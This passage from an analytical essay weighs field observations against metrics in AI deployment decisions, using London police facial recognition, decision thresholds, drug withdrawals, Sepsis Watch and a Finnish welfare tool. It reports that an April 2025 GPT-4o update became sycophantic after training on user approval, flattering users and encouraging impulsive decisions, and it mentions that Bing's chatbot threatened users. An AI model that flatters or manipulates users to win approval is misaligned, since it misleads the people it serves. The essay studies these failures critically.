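| How many alerts did nobody confirm as right? | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| How many faces produced a false alert? | The Met's method | About 0.1% |

Evaluators of an earlier trial in South Wales used the calculation in the first row as their false positive rate. This calculation counts a match as correct if the officers agreed with it, so it cannot reveal matches that the officers and the software both got wrong.

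In a later deployment, at Oxford Circus in February 2020, facial recognition cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology. The error rate was therefore 0.08% as a share of faces scanned, but 88% as a share of alerts.

Both figures can be accurate because very few passers-by are on a watchlist. Let w be the share of passers-by who are on it, t the share of those people whom the system detects, and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. For each person who walks past, the expected number of correct alerts is wt and the expected number of false alerts is (1 − w)f. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

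wt / [wt + (1 − w)f]

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later tested the Met's software. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* reports that, with a cut-off of 0.6, the system detected 89% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged 0.017% of others, or about one in 6,000. With those values, the formula gives the following results.

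| Passers-by who are on the watchlist | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

The software is the same in every row and only the crowd differs, so a force that wants most of its alerts to be right has to choose places where wanted people are likely to be, as well as good software. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. The system wrongly flagged only about one face in 330,000, yet all of its alerts were wrong. A single alert is far too few, however, to estimate how often alerts are wrong.

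Which figure matters depends on the decision. A commuter can use the rate per face to judge how likely the cameras are to cause trouble on the way to work. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that are right to judge how much to doubt the match before stopping someone. A police chief deciding whether to deploy the system needs both figures, as well as the number of wanted people who walk past undetected. Fussey could not have counted those people, since nobody on the street knew who they were, but researchers in a laboratory can count misses by putting volunteers on the watchlist.

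### What the observers saw

The field report describes much that no error rate would have shown. Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to stop the person when in doubt. Officers first rejected an alert midway through the third test that Fussey watched. They heard at briefings that an alert alone never proved an identity, but at one briefing an officer also said the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

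The way the teams worked made stops more likely. Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still debating a match, and every time, the street team tried to stop the person, even if the control room later decided against it. At the last Romford test, the working rule was to intervene when opinion in the control van was split. Teams had less time to think when radios and tablets broke, or when officers were placed right beside the cameras, where a person would walk past them within seconds of an alert.

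At Romford, the street teams also had phones that received the alerts directly. Officers with phones never overruled a decision to stop someone, but they frequently overruled decisions not to. At the last test, they made the decisive choice at least five times, and were right twice and wrong three times. One of the people they wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged the match not credible.

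The alert-by-alert record also shows that arrests only loosely track accuracy. In Soho and Romford, officers confirmed eight correct matches and made eight arrests after alerts, but these were not the same eight people. Officers let one correctly matched man go because the courts had already dealt with his case, and they arrested one falsely matched person who happened to be wanted for something else. Counting arrests as successes would therefore include the false match and leave out the correct one.

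The officers knew that human rights researchers were watching, so they had some reason to look careful. Being observed therefore probably didn't cause the presumption to intervene, unless they thought that arrests would make a better impression than restraint. Six days of observation can also support this finding better than the 19%, because it describes how teams worked rather than giving a precise rate.

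Fussey and Murray call the officers' judgement of matches "extremely unreliable", which is somewhat too strong. If all 16 alerts they rejected were wrong, officers accepted all eight correct matches and 14 of the 30 wrong ones, excluding the four people they lost. They were then about 2.1 times as likely to accept a correct match as a wrong one, and this likelihood ratio would be lower if they had rejected any correct matches. Their judgement was better than chance, but much too weak a filter for a system whose alerts were mostly wrong.

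### The police response

Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the researchers urged the Met to stop testing. The Met had seen a draft and chosen not to use its right of reply. After publication it said it was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone" and insisted that it had a legal basis for the pilot. It had finished its trials by then, and by February 2020 it was using the cameras operationally.

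The Metropolitan Police did raise the cut-off. The trials used 0.55, and the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* says that it now uses at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert in Soho and Romford, so readers can work out which of those 37 alerts a higher cut-off would have kept.

| Outcome in Soho and Romford | 0.55 (as used) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
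|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed right | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Confirmed wrong | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected by officers | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Lost in the crowd | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All alerts | 37 | 9 | 3 |

Raising the cut-off to 0.60 would have removed eight of the nine confirmed errors and lost two of the eight correct matches. Raising it to 0.64 would have removed every known error, but also most of the correct matches. The sample is small and comes from 2018 and 2019 software, and newer software may separate faces better. Even so, much of what went wrong in the trials seems to have come from a setting the Met could quickly change.

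Observers found that the officers' phones at Romford also listed matches below the cut-off. The boy's alert scored 0.56, so a cut-off of 0.60 would have kept it off the control room's screen but not necessarily off the officers' phones. Someone with only the scores would have assumed that the new cut-off solved the problem.

The Met's recent figures are far better than those from the trials. It reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces that passed its cameras in 2025, about one in 250,000. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met made 962 arrests after deployments in the year to September 2025, and the system falsely flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes.

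These figures call for some caution because the Met produced them itself, and they depend on how it classifies alerts that nobody checks, which were nearly half of the total in the trials. Arrests are also a poor measure of correct alerts. Suffolk police reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, including two during a deployment that produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. But the Met would have to be misclassifying an enormous number of alerts for its error rates to be as high as in 2019, so the finding that most alerts are wrong is out of date for London.

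It is much less clear that the presumption to intervene has gone. Officers spoke to six of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025. In the trials, they stopped at least 14 of 30 such people (47%). Ten cases are too few to show a change, and matches that pass a stricter cut-off are harder to reject because the faces are more alike. The improvement therefore seems to come from software that gives officers fewer wrong alerts. There is no sign in the published figures that officers have become better at spotting wrong alerts.

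### A test for bias with few errors

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the system for the Met, with Home Office funding. It found settings at which differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. The Met says this makes the system balanced for ethnicity and gender at the cut-offs it uses. In 2025 the Met and its critics disputed what the results at cut-offs of 0.56 and 0.6 showed.

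The stricter setting leaves few errors to compare. Suppose a test has equal numbers of people from two groups, and the software is twice as likely to flag members of one group wrongly. If the test produces only six false alerts, only a six-to-nil split would be statistically significant, and the chance of that is about 9%. With 60 false alerts, the test would detect the difference about two times in three. A stricter cut-off can therefore reduce the number of people police stop by mistake while hiding an inequality between the groups.

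Operational data can fill part of this gap. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. How surprising this is depends on who walked past the cameras. If errors were equally likely for everyone, the chance of eight or more of the ten being Black would be about 1 in 600 if 30% of the people scanned were Black, and about 1 in 18 if half were. The Met could therefore make these ten cases quite informative by estimating the ethnic mix of the crowds. Essex Police paused its use of the technology in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident that operations could resume.

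### What the courts decided

Fussey and Murray also thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the London trials unlawful, because no law explicitly authorised them and no clear public guidance limited them. No court ruled on those trials, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police on similar grounds, finding that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

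The Met's policy reached the High Court in 2026. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom the system matched to his brother near London Bridge in February 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) record in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that officers doubted the match but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met later paid him a settlement. Fussey saw the same conduct five years earlier, and Thompson's case shows that the presumption to intervene outlived the trials in at least one instance, though not how common such stops are.

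On 21 April 2026 the court found that the Met's September 2024 policy was clear enough to be lawful. The judges stressed that they were not deciding the merits of facial recognition, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), the judgment also left open whether the deployments were necessary or discriminatory, and whether the policy could cover permanent cameras. Thompson said he would appeal.

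The judgment therefore does not contradict the field report, although the Met's commissioner presented the judgment as confirmation that the force was using the technology responsibly. The court examined whether a written policy limits officers' discretion, while Fussey and Murray examined how officers used their discretion under an earlier policy. Mondaq's *Lessons For AI Use By Public Authorities* notes that the court excluded large parts of one witness statement as opinion and refused expert evidence it considered unenlightening. Yet the court accepted the police's "operational experience" as a basis for deciding where to put cameras, because it took the phrase to mean specialist knowledge rather than hunches.

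In November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific statute and an independent watchdog that could seek an injunction against a police force that breaks the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces would also have to use technology that has passed independent tests for bias. Those tests would cover the software, but the watchdog could find the kind of problem that Fussey found only if it also sent people into control rooms.

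The same announcement reports that fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in six months and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* adds that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, with one false alert. Anyone considering a halt would have to count the arrests as a real benefit. The fall in crime is weaker evidence because it rests only on a before-and-after comparison in one district.

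### A ChatGPT update that felt slightly off

In London, much of the apparent conflict came from different denominators. The second case depended on what the metrics could detect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

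OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the launch. The company ran automated evaluations of skills and behaviour, as well as safety evaluations, which were mostly about harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

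OpenAI's evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether those remarks alone justified holding back the update, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

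OpenAI faced the same choice as a manager with a worrying field report and reassuring metrics, although the testers' unease was not strictly a field finding. The testers were not ethnographers, and they were judging the model's conversation rather than watching users in their own setting.

The evaluations and the testers measured different things. OpenAI's launch checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass all of them. The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, while the testers asked whether the model behaved as OpenAI's published principles require. Those two standards usually agree, but they conflict when a model flatters users, because people enjoy flattery. A thumbs-up also usually records a reaction to one answer, whereas a tester who talks to a model at length can notice that it agrees with everything.

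The favourable A/B result may even have been evidence that the update was sycophantic. Suppose a harmless update wins its user test 70% of the time and a sycophantic one wins 90% of the time. A win then multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. These figures are invented, but the direction is plausible because OpenAI believes user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had also trained the updated model with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this reward probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The training therefore pushed the model towards the kind of approval that the A/B test then measured. A good test score is less informative when the model has been trained towards what the test measures.

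### How often testers are wrong

OpenAI said that launching was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first.

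The lesson is sound about the metrics, since evaluations that cannot detect sycophancy should not override the judgment of a person who might have detected it. It is harder to say how much weight the testers' remarks deserved, for two reasons.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. "Slightly off" could have meant many different faults or harmless changes, such as more exclamation marks, so it should raise the probability of any particular fault only a little. It looks like a warning about sycophancy in hindsight because we now know what was wrong.

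The other problem is that nobody has published how often such remarks are mistaken. People know about this one because the launch failed. If testers also felt uneasy about updates that went well, OpenAI had no reason to write about it. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault and testers flag 60% of those. The value of a flag then depends almost entirely on how often they flag harmless updates.

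| Harmless updates that testers flag | Chance that a flagged update has a serious fault | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 14% | 6 |
| 50% | 6% | 16 |

If testers flag only 5% of harmless updates, a company would be reckless to launch a flagged update without further checks, but if they flag 50%, a flag adds almost nothing to what the company already believed. The rate also rises with the number of testers. If a dozen people try a harmless update, and each independently has a 5% chance of disliking its tone, there is a 46% chance that at least one will object. A report that "some testers" felt uneasy should therefore include how many people tested the model and how many of them noticed anything, because it needs a denominator as much as the Met's false alerts do.

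Waiting for real launches would be a slow way to measure how often testers raise false alarms. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if testers had looked at five harmless updates and flagged none, the 95% upper confidence limit on their false-alarm rate would be 45%.

OpenAI could learn faster with a blind trial. It could give testers a mix of harmless versions and versions with known faults, including the one from April 2025, without telling them which was which. The trial would show how many faults testers catch, how many false alarms they raise, and whether they can describe a problem well enough for engineers to look for it. If a tester reports that "it agreed with me when I was plainly mistaken," engineers can check that in an afternoon.

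OpenAI's promise to block launches does not specify how many testers must object, how sure they must be, who decides, or what would clear an update after an objection. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the company keeps the promise, because a blocked launch is not public unless OpenAI announces it. A dated record of every flag, the decision that followed and the outcome would let an outside evaluator check and, over time, calculate the missing rate of false alarms.

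A flag can lead to further testing before anyone decides whether to block a release. In April 2025, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for examples, then run both the update and the previous version on a few hundred prompts in which the user was wrong. If the update had agreed with users far more often, the company would have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B test, and the release would have been delayed only briefly.

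## How much evidence is needed to halt, modify or approve a deployment

How much evidence a decision-maker needs depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would cause. OpenAI could have held back its April 2025 update for a few days with little harm, so even a vague warning from testers was reason enough to do so. A hospital would need a stronger warning before it switched off a tool that helps nurses find sick patients early.

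### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot manage this risk without making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends, in Rudner's words, on "how serious a mistake would be". A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

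The philosopher Heather Douglas developed the argument with an example about dioxin, a toxic chemical (summarised in Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*). Toxicologists who test whether dioxin causes cancer in animals have to choose how many false alarms to tolerate. A stricter standard of evidence produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation that costs industry money, while missed effects damage public health. Douglas concludes that toxicologists should weigh these consequences when they set the standard.

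Rudner rejected the objection that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This is a fair point about field reports, since an observer has to interpret a scene before a safety officer can calculate anything.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject the inductive risk argument. They think scientists can set standards of evidence on scientific grounds alone, and that using social values would encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder. But they separate whether evidence is good enough for science from whether it is good enough for a practical decision. So even on their view, a hospital can consider the consequences of error when it decides whether to switch off a tool.

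The dispute matters more for the person who writes the report. An observer who worries about patients may describe an ambiguous scene as a failure, to be on the safe side. If the safety officer then acts on a low probability of harm for the same reason, the same worry is counted twice. It is better for the observer to describe the ambiguity and for the officer to weigh the consequences openly.

### A threshold for halting

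Let p be the probability that a system is harmful. Let C be the cost of halting it if it is safe, and L the cost of continuing with it if it is harmful. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Halting is a mistake only if the system is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Continuing is a mistake only if the system is harmful, so its expected cost is pL. Halting is the better choice when

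pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the decision-maker should halt when

p > C / (C + L)

After one scene at one site, the safety officer put the probability that the triage tool generally causes delays at 9/58, or about 16%. If continuing with a harmful tool is 19 times as bad as halting a safe one, the threshold for halting is 5%, and the officer should halt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the officer should not halt. At a probability of 9/58, the officer should halt only if continuing with a harmful tool is more than about 5.4 times as bad as halting a safe one.

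The formula also gives the strength of evidence the officer needs. If the officer starts from a belief of 2%, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 49 × C / L.

| L compared with C | Threshold for halting | Likelihood ratio needed from a 2% prior | Does 16% justify halting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 49 | No |
| 5 times | 17% | 9.8 | Narrowly not |
| 19 times | 5% | 2.6 | Yes |
| 49 times | 2% | 1 | Yes |

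In the last row, the officer's belief was already at the threshold before the observer arrived. Anyone who thinks the stakes are higher than this row assumes should have halted the tool without waiting for a field report.

A threshold also makes the exact values of the invented probabilities matter less. The officer's belief ranged from 1.5% to 77% across nine combinations of priors and likelihood ratios. Seven of the nine results exceed 5%, so an officer with that threshold would halt the tool under most of the combinations. Only one clearly exceeds 50%.

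The values of L and C are as open to dispute as the probabilities. L is the harm the system causes beyond what would occur with whatever replaced it. If nurses without the tool would miss just as many patients, L is zero even though the tool causes delays. A supplier may include lost sales in C, whereas a patient would not. In London, the police and the researchers who studied their facial recognition trials disagreed partly about how to weigh arrests against wrongful stops, and a better estimate of the error rate would not have settled that.

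### Modifying instead of halting

A modification can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of harm than a halt. Suppose the hospital could keep the triage tool but have a nurse make hourly rechecks of patients without alerts. Let C be 100 units. The rechecks cost 3 units whether or not the tool is harmful, and prevent half the harm if it is. With a 9/58 probability that the tool is harmful, the expected costs are as follows.

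| Action | If L is 100 | If L is 1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 16 | 295 |
| Add the rechecks | 11 | 150 |
| Halt | 84 | 84 |

When the two mistakes are equally serious, rechecks are the best choice at any belief between 6% and about 65%. A field finding too weak to justify halting the system can therefore still justify an easy repair. When L is 19 times C, rechecks that leave half the harm in place are not enough, and the hospital should halt the tool until it finds a better repair.

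### Whether to wait for another observation

The officer can also send an observer to a second site before deciding. There is a 22% chance that the same scene would recur there, which would raise the officer's belief to 62%. If it did not recur, the belief would return to 2%.

If C and L are both 100, the best immediate decision is to continue, at an expected cost of 15.5. With the second visit, the officer would halt if the scene recurred and continue if it did not. The expected cost would then be 10, with 8.4 from halting a safe tool and 1.6 from continuing with a harmful one, so the visit is worth up to 5.5 units. If L is 1,900 instead, the visit is worth about 47 units because it gives the officer a good chance of avoiding a costly halt.

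Keynes could not find a principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. For anyone who accepts the estimates, this calculation provides a rule for stopping when the burden of making another observation would outweigh its value to the decision. An observation has no value if it cannot change the decision. For example, if L were 99 times C, the threshold would be 1%, and the officer would halt the tool even after a clean second visit.

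Someone must still decide whether to leave the tool on while the observer is away. If the costs above cover a year and the visit takes two weeks, leaving the tool on when L is 1,900 has an expected cost of about 11 units, compared with 3 for pausing it. When L is 100, leaving it on has an expected cost of less than one unit. Waiting for more evidence can therefore mean waiting with the tool on or off, and the same threshold applies to both. If every hospital paused the tool, the observer could not watch it in use. Pausing it at the site with the problem while another site continues under closer supervision protects some patients and lets the observer keep gathering evidence.

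A pause is usually easier to undo than an injury. But a hospital that abandons a tool may lose trained staff and its contract with the supplier, and those losses should be counted in C. Approval can also be hard to reverse, for example if the hospital dismisses the staff who previously did the work.

### Small samples and the burden of proof

These ideas support a popular argument that a few field observations can stop a system but cannot clear it.

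1. One well-documented case can show that a system causes a serious harm, and how.
2. A few observations without harm cannot show that the harm is rare.
3. Continuing with a harmful system costs much more than halting a safe one, so a modest probability of harm is enough to justify a halt.
4. People can undo a halt or a modification, but often not an injury.
5. Approval requires good evidence that serious harm is rare.
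6. A small sample can therefore justify halting or modifying a system, but not approving it.

The second premise is well supported for rare harms, because 11 visits without a problem are still consistent with a problem rate of 24%. The first premise is weaker, because an observer who sees a delay cannot see what would have happened to the patient without it.

The third premise fails when a system does a lot of good. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports a before-and-after study of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in two emergency departments. After the departments began using the tool, the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points. Other changes may explain part of the fall. But if the tool caused all of it, switching the tool off would lead to about 19 more deaths for every 1,000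 patients with sepsis. C would then consist of those deaths, and the officer could not assume that halting was the cautious choice.

The fifth premise is a rule about the burden of proof, which determines who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody does. It does not follow from the threshold formula. If the threshold is 5% and the officer's prior probability of harm is 2%, then under the formula the officer should approve the system without any fieldwork. Many institutions reject that result, with good reason, because a supplier could get approval just by persuading people that its product is probably fine. Requiring evidence also gives the supplier a reason to collect it.

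After approval, the burden of proof often moves to the critics. With the same evidence, one hospital could then refuse to buy a tool while another refuses to remove it. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the second hospital would have to pay for the change and has its own records of the tool in use, but the rest is only a preference for leaving things as they are.

A rule that one bad scene always halts a system would halt most harmless tools, because anyone who looks long enough can find one. The threshold formula avoids this problem if the officer knows about the search. For example, the scene from the 20-site search left the belief at 2.3%, below a 5% threshold.

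Field evidence can also support approval when approval depends on a safeguard that people operate. Suppose a hospital will approve the triage tool only if nurses catch most of the patients it misses. If nurses catch all of the first 14 such patients an observer sees, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is 19%. That could be enough for a limited trial with close supervision, but not for a safeguard that must work 99% of the time. The hospital should also discount the result somewhat, because nurses may be more careful when someone is watching.

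Fieldwork can show that a safeguard works poorly in practice. In the London trials, officers were supposed to reject false matches, but they accepted 14 of the 30 whose outcome is known. Approving a deployment that relied on their judgement would have been a mistake, however well the software scored in the laboratory.

A small sample can justify a temporary halt when the possible harm is grave and the system's benefits are modest, and it can justify an easy modification in many more cases. It cannot show that a rare harm is absent, but it can help justify approving a system for supervised use at one site.

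### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Regulators must also decide how much evidence to require, but on a larger scale. When the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, similarly argues that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

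Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and benchmarks are often a poor guide to what happens when people use a system. Their point about measurement applies directly to ethnography, which can uncover harms that nobody yet knows how to count.

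They also warn against trusting a record without failures, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Even if every launch were equally risky, nine successes could not rule out a failure rate of up to 28%. Engineers who took those successes as proof of safety made the mistake described in the second premise above.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with a system, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring labels is procedural. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because reports, registers and outside assessments produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process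 measures, including incident reports and monitoring after release. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union fully required reports on monitoring after release.

The threshold formula supports much of this. A reporting duty is far less burdensome than a ban, so a much lower probability of harm can justify it. If an ethnographer finds that one clinic's patients go without results because an AI tool rejects their photographs, a health ministry could reasonably order every clinic to count rejected photographs for a month, but it should not ban the tool on that evidence.

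Casper and colleagues also give a good reason to make documentation compulsory. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because someone could later use the documents to sue them. Without a legal duty to document dangers, a company therefore has a reason to avoid commissioning fieldwork that might find some.

They are less convincing when they treat the downside of process rules as practically negligible. Their example is a duty to register expensive models, which would affect a few large companies. But a small hospital that had to document every AI tool it used would lose staff time it might otherwise spend on patients. A report also doesn't reduce harm unless somebody has to act on it.

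The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Many advocates of evidence-based policy also want companies to disclose more and governments to monitor harms and protect independent researchers. The two sides still disagree, mostly about what to do while evidence is being gathered. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not show that the article's proposed standard is too high.

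### Medicines withdrawn on case reports

Drug regulators have long halted products on evidence from a few cases. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before regulators or manufacturers first withdrew each product. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), that evidence was case reports. Only 33 withdrawals had support from a randomised trial or a systematic review.

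This is a useful precedent for acting on small samples, but a weaker one than the 71% suggests. The category also includes case-control studies, which compare patients who had a reaction with others who did not, so some of the 330 may have rested on more than anecdotes. Reliance on case reports has also declined, from 85% of withdrawn products launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group contains only 26 products.

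The review also covers only withdrawn products, so it cannot show how often regulators saw similar reports and rightly left a drug on sale, or how many of the 462 withdrawals were mistakes. Fewer than 2% of the new drugs that the US regulator approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. Since most drugs harm some patients, regulators evidently do not withdraw a drug after every bad reaction.

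They also did not always act quickly or agree with each other. The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and three years for drugs launched after 1960. Only 43 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Onakpoya and colleagues see this as inconsistency, though they do not know in which countries each product was sold. They point out that a withdrawal can deprive patients of an effective treatment, and suggest temporary suspensions while researchers carry out formal studies. In the triage example, this would mean keeping the system off during the studies.

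A case report about a drug usually applies to other sites better than a field finding about an AI system does. A pill contains the same substance in every hospital, although patients differ. The effect of a triage tool depends much more on who reads the alerts and how many nurses are on shift. An AI regulator as ready to act as drug regulators are would therefore have more reason than they do to check a second site first.

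### Changes to Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used findings from clinicians to modify an AI system without halting it. The system, Sepsis Watch, estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis. Nurses on a rapid response team monitor the scores on a tablet and phone the emergency doctor about high-risk patients.

The developers invited the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish to study the project before the launch, and she did about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation for *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018). The developers had learned that statistics persuaded hospital administrators, while individual cases did more to persuade frontline clinicians. A report that contains only one of these may therefore fail to convince one of the two groups that have to act on it, even if it is sound.

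After the launch, Elish shadowed nurses and doctors and found they had made up their own explanations for the alerts, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article in WIRED. One nurse wrongly believed the system searched medical records for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Elish and Watkins write that nurses also did much hidden "repair work" to make the tool function, such as finding tactful ways to give doctors a risk score.

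Mark Sendak, a leader of the project, told WIRED that Elish's findings were more worrying than he had expected. His team changed its training and documentation. The article attributes those changes to feedback from the nurse Dina Sarro and her colleagues, so the fieldwork may have contributed but was not necessarily the cause. In any case, better training took little effort and addressed a plausible risk, so the team did not need to know what share of clinicians held false beliefs before starting it.

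A separate interview study led to more specific changes. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight rapid response nurses for an average of 35 minutes. The nurses generally trusted the tool. The doctors were more sceptical, and complained that calls interrupted them and often gave them no new information. The team then gave nurses more space for written comments and made the graphs of risk over time less prominent. It also stopped requiring a call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment.

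Fifteen interviews are ample evidence for a larger comment box, because the team could easily reverse the change if nurses disliked it. Dropping some of the calls is riskier, because a doctor who rules out sepsis may be wrong, and the call was a chance to reconsider. The interviews show that doctors found the calls disruptive, but not how many mistakes the calls prevented. The hospital could find out by checking how many patients without a call later turned out to have sepsis.

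Four of the 15 participants had helped to develop the programme, which Sandhu acknowledges could have biased the findings in its favour. This possible bias is a stronger reason to discount their praise than their complaints.

Sendak told the newsletter The Batch that a trial from November 2018 to July 2019 found significantly faster responses to sepsis. Duke later extended the tool to two community hospitals. The trial supports keeping the tool, but it did not test the individual modifications.

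### A Finnish tool that nobody stopped

Evidence of failure changes nothing if the people in charge have not decided what would make them stop. *AI innovation at the boundaries* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) followed a team in a Finnish public organisation for nearly 18 months as it developed a tool based on a large language model. The tool was meant to help claims specialists navigate scattered, frequently changing guidance on welfare benefits.

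*Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, from the University of Eastern Finland, describes a project that continued even though its tool repeatedly fell short in accuracy, precision and consistency. The researchers identified nine justifications that kept the project going. Five were about the tool: efficiency, cost savings, employees' well-being, fairness to citizens, and the tool's desirability. The other four presented speed, boldness and experimentation as good in themselves, and setbacks as a normal part of learning.

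Choroszewicz and Rannisto explain in a blog post, *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, that the tool's opacity made it hard to say why it failed, and so hard to agree on a decisive reason to stop. The team increasingly looked for solutions in staff training, prompts and document formats rather than in the tool itself. Several times it also expected better language models to solve the problem, and they did not.

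Those disappointments should have lowered the team's confidence. Suppose the team began with a 50% belief that the approach could work, and that if it could, each new model had a 40% chance of making it work. After three failed upgrades, the belief should fall to

0.5 × 0.6³ / (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5) = 18%

If a team treats a successful test as progress and a failed one as valuable learning, no result can count against the project. Further tests then cannot affect the decision to continue, because the team will continue whatever the results. Rules that require only more evidence have the same weakness, since an agency could comply with every duty to test and report without ever considering whether to stop.

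Continuing may have been reasonable. The tool was still being developed and tested, so an error would have done less damage than in a system that already decided claims, and a working version could have saved specialists a lot of time. If the tests required few resources, even an 18% chance of success might have justified another one. The study covers a single project, so it cannot show how many others continue for similar reasons, but it does show that a critical field report would probably not have stopped this one. The team already knew that the tool gave unreliable answers but had not agreed on how unreliable it would have to be for them to give up.

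## Procedures that combine field findings with numerical risk thresholds

The Finnish team could have agreed in advance how many errors it would tolerate. A numerical limit makes it harder to explain failures away. But a field report rarely contains a number to compare with the limit, so an organisation also needs a procedure for deciding what the report changes.

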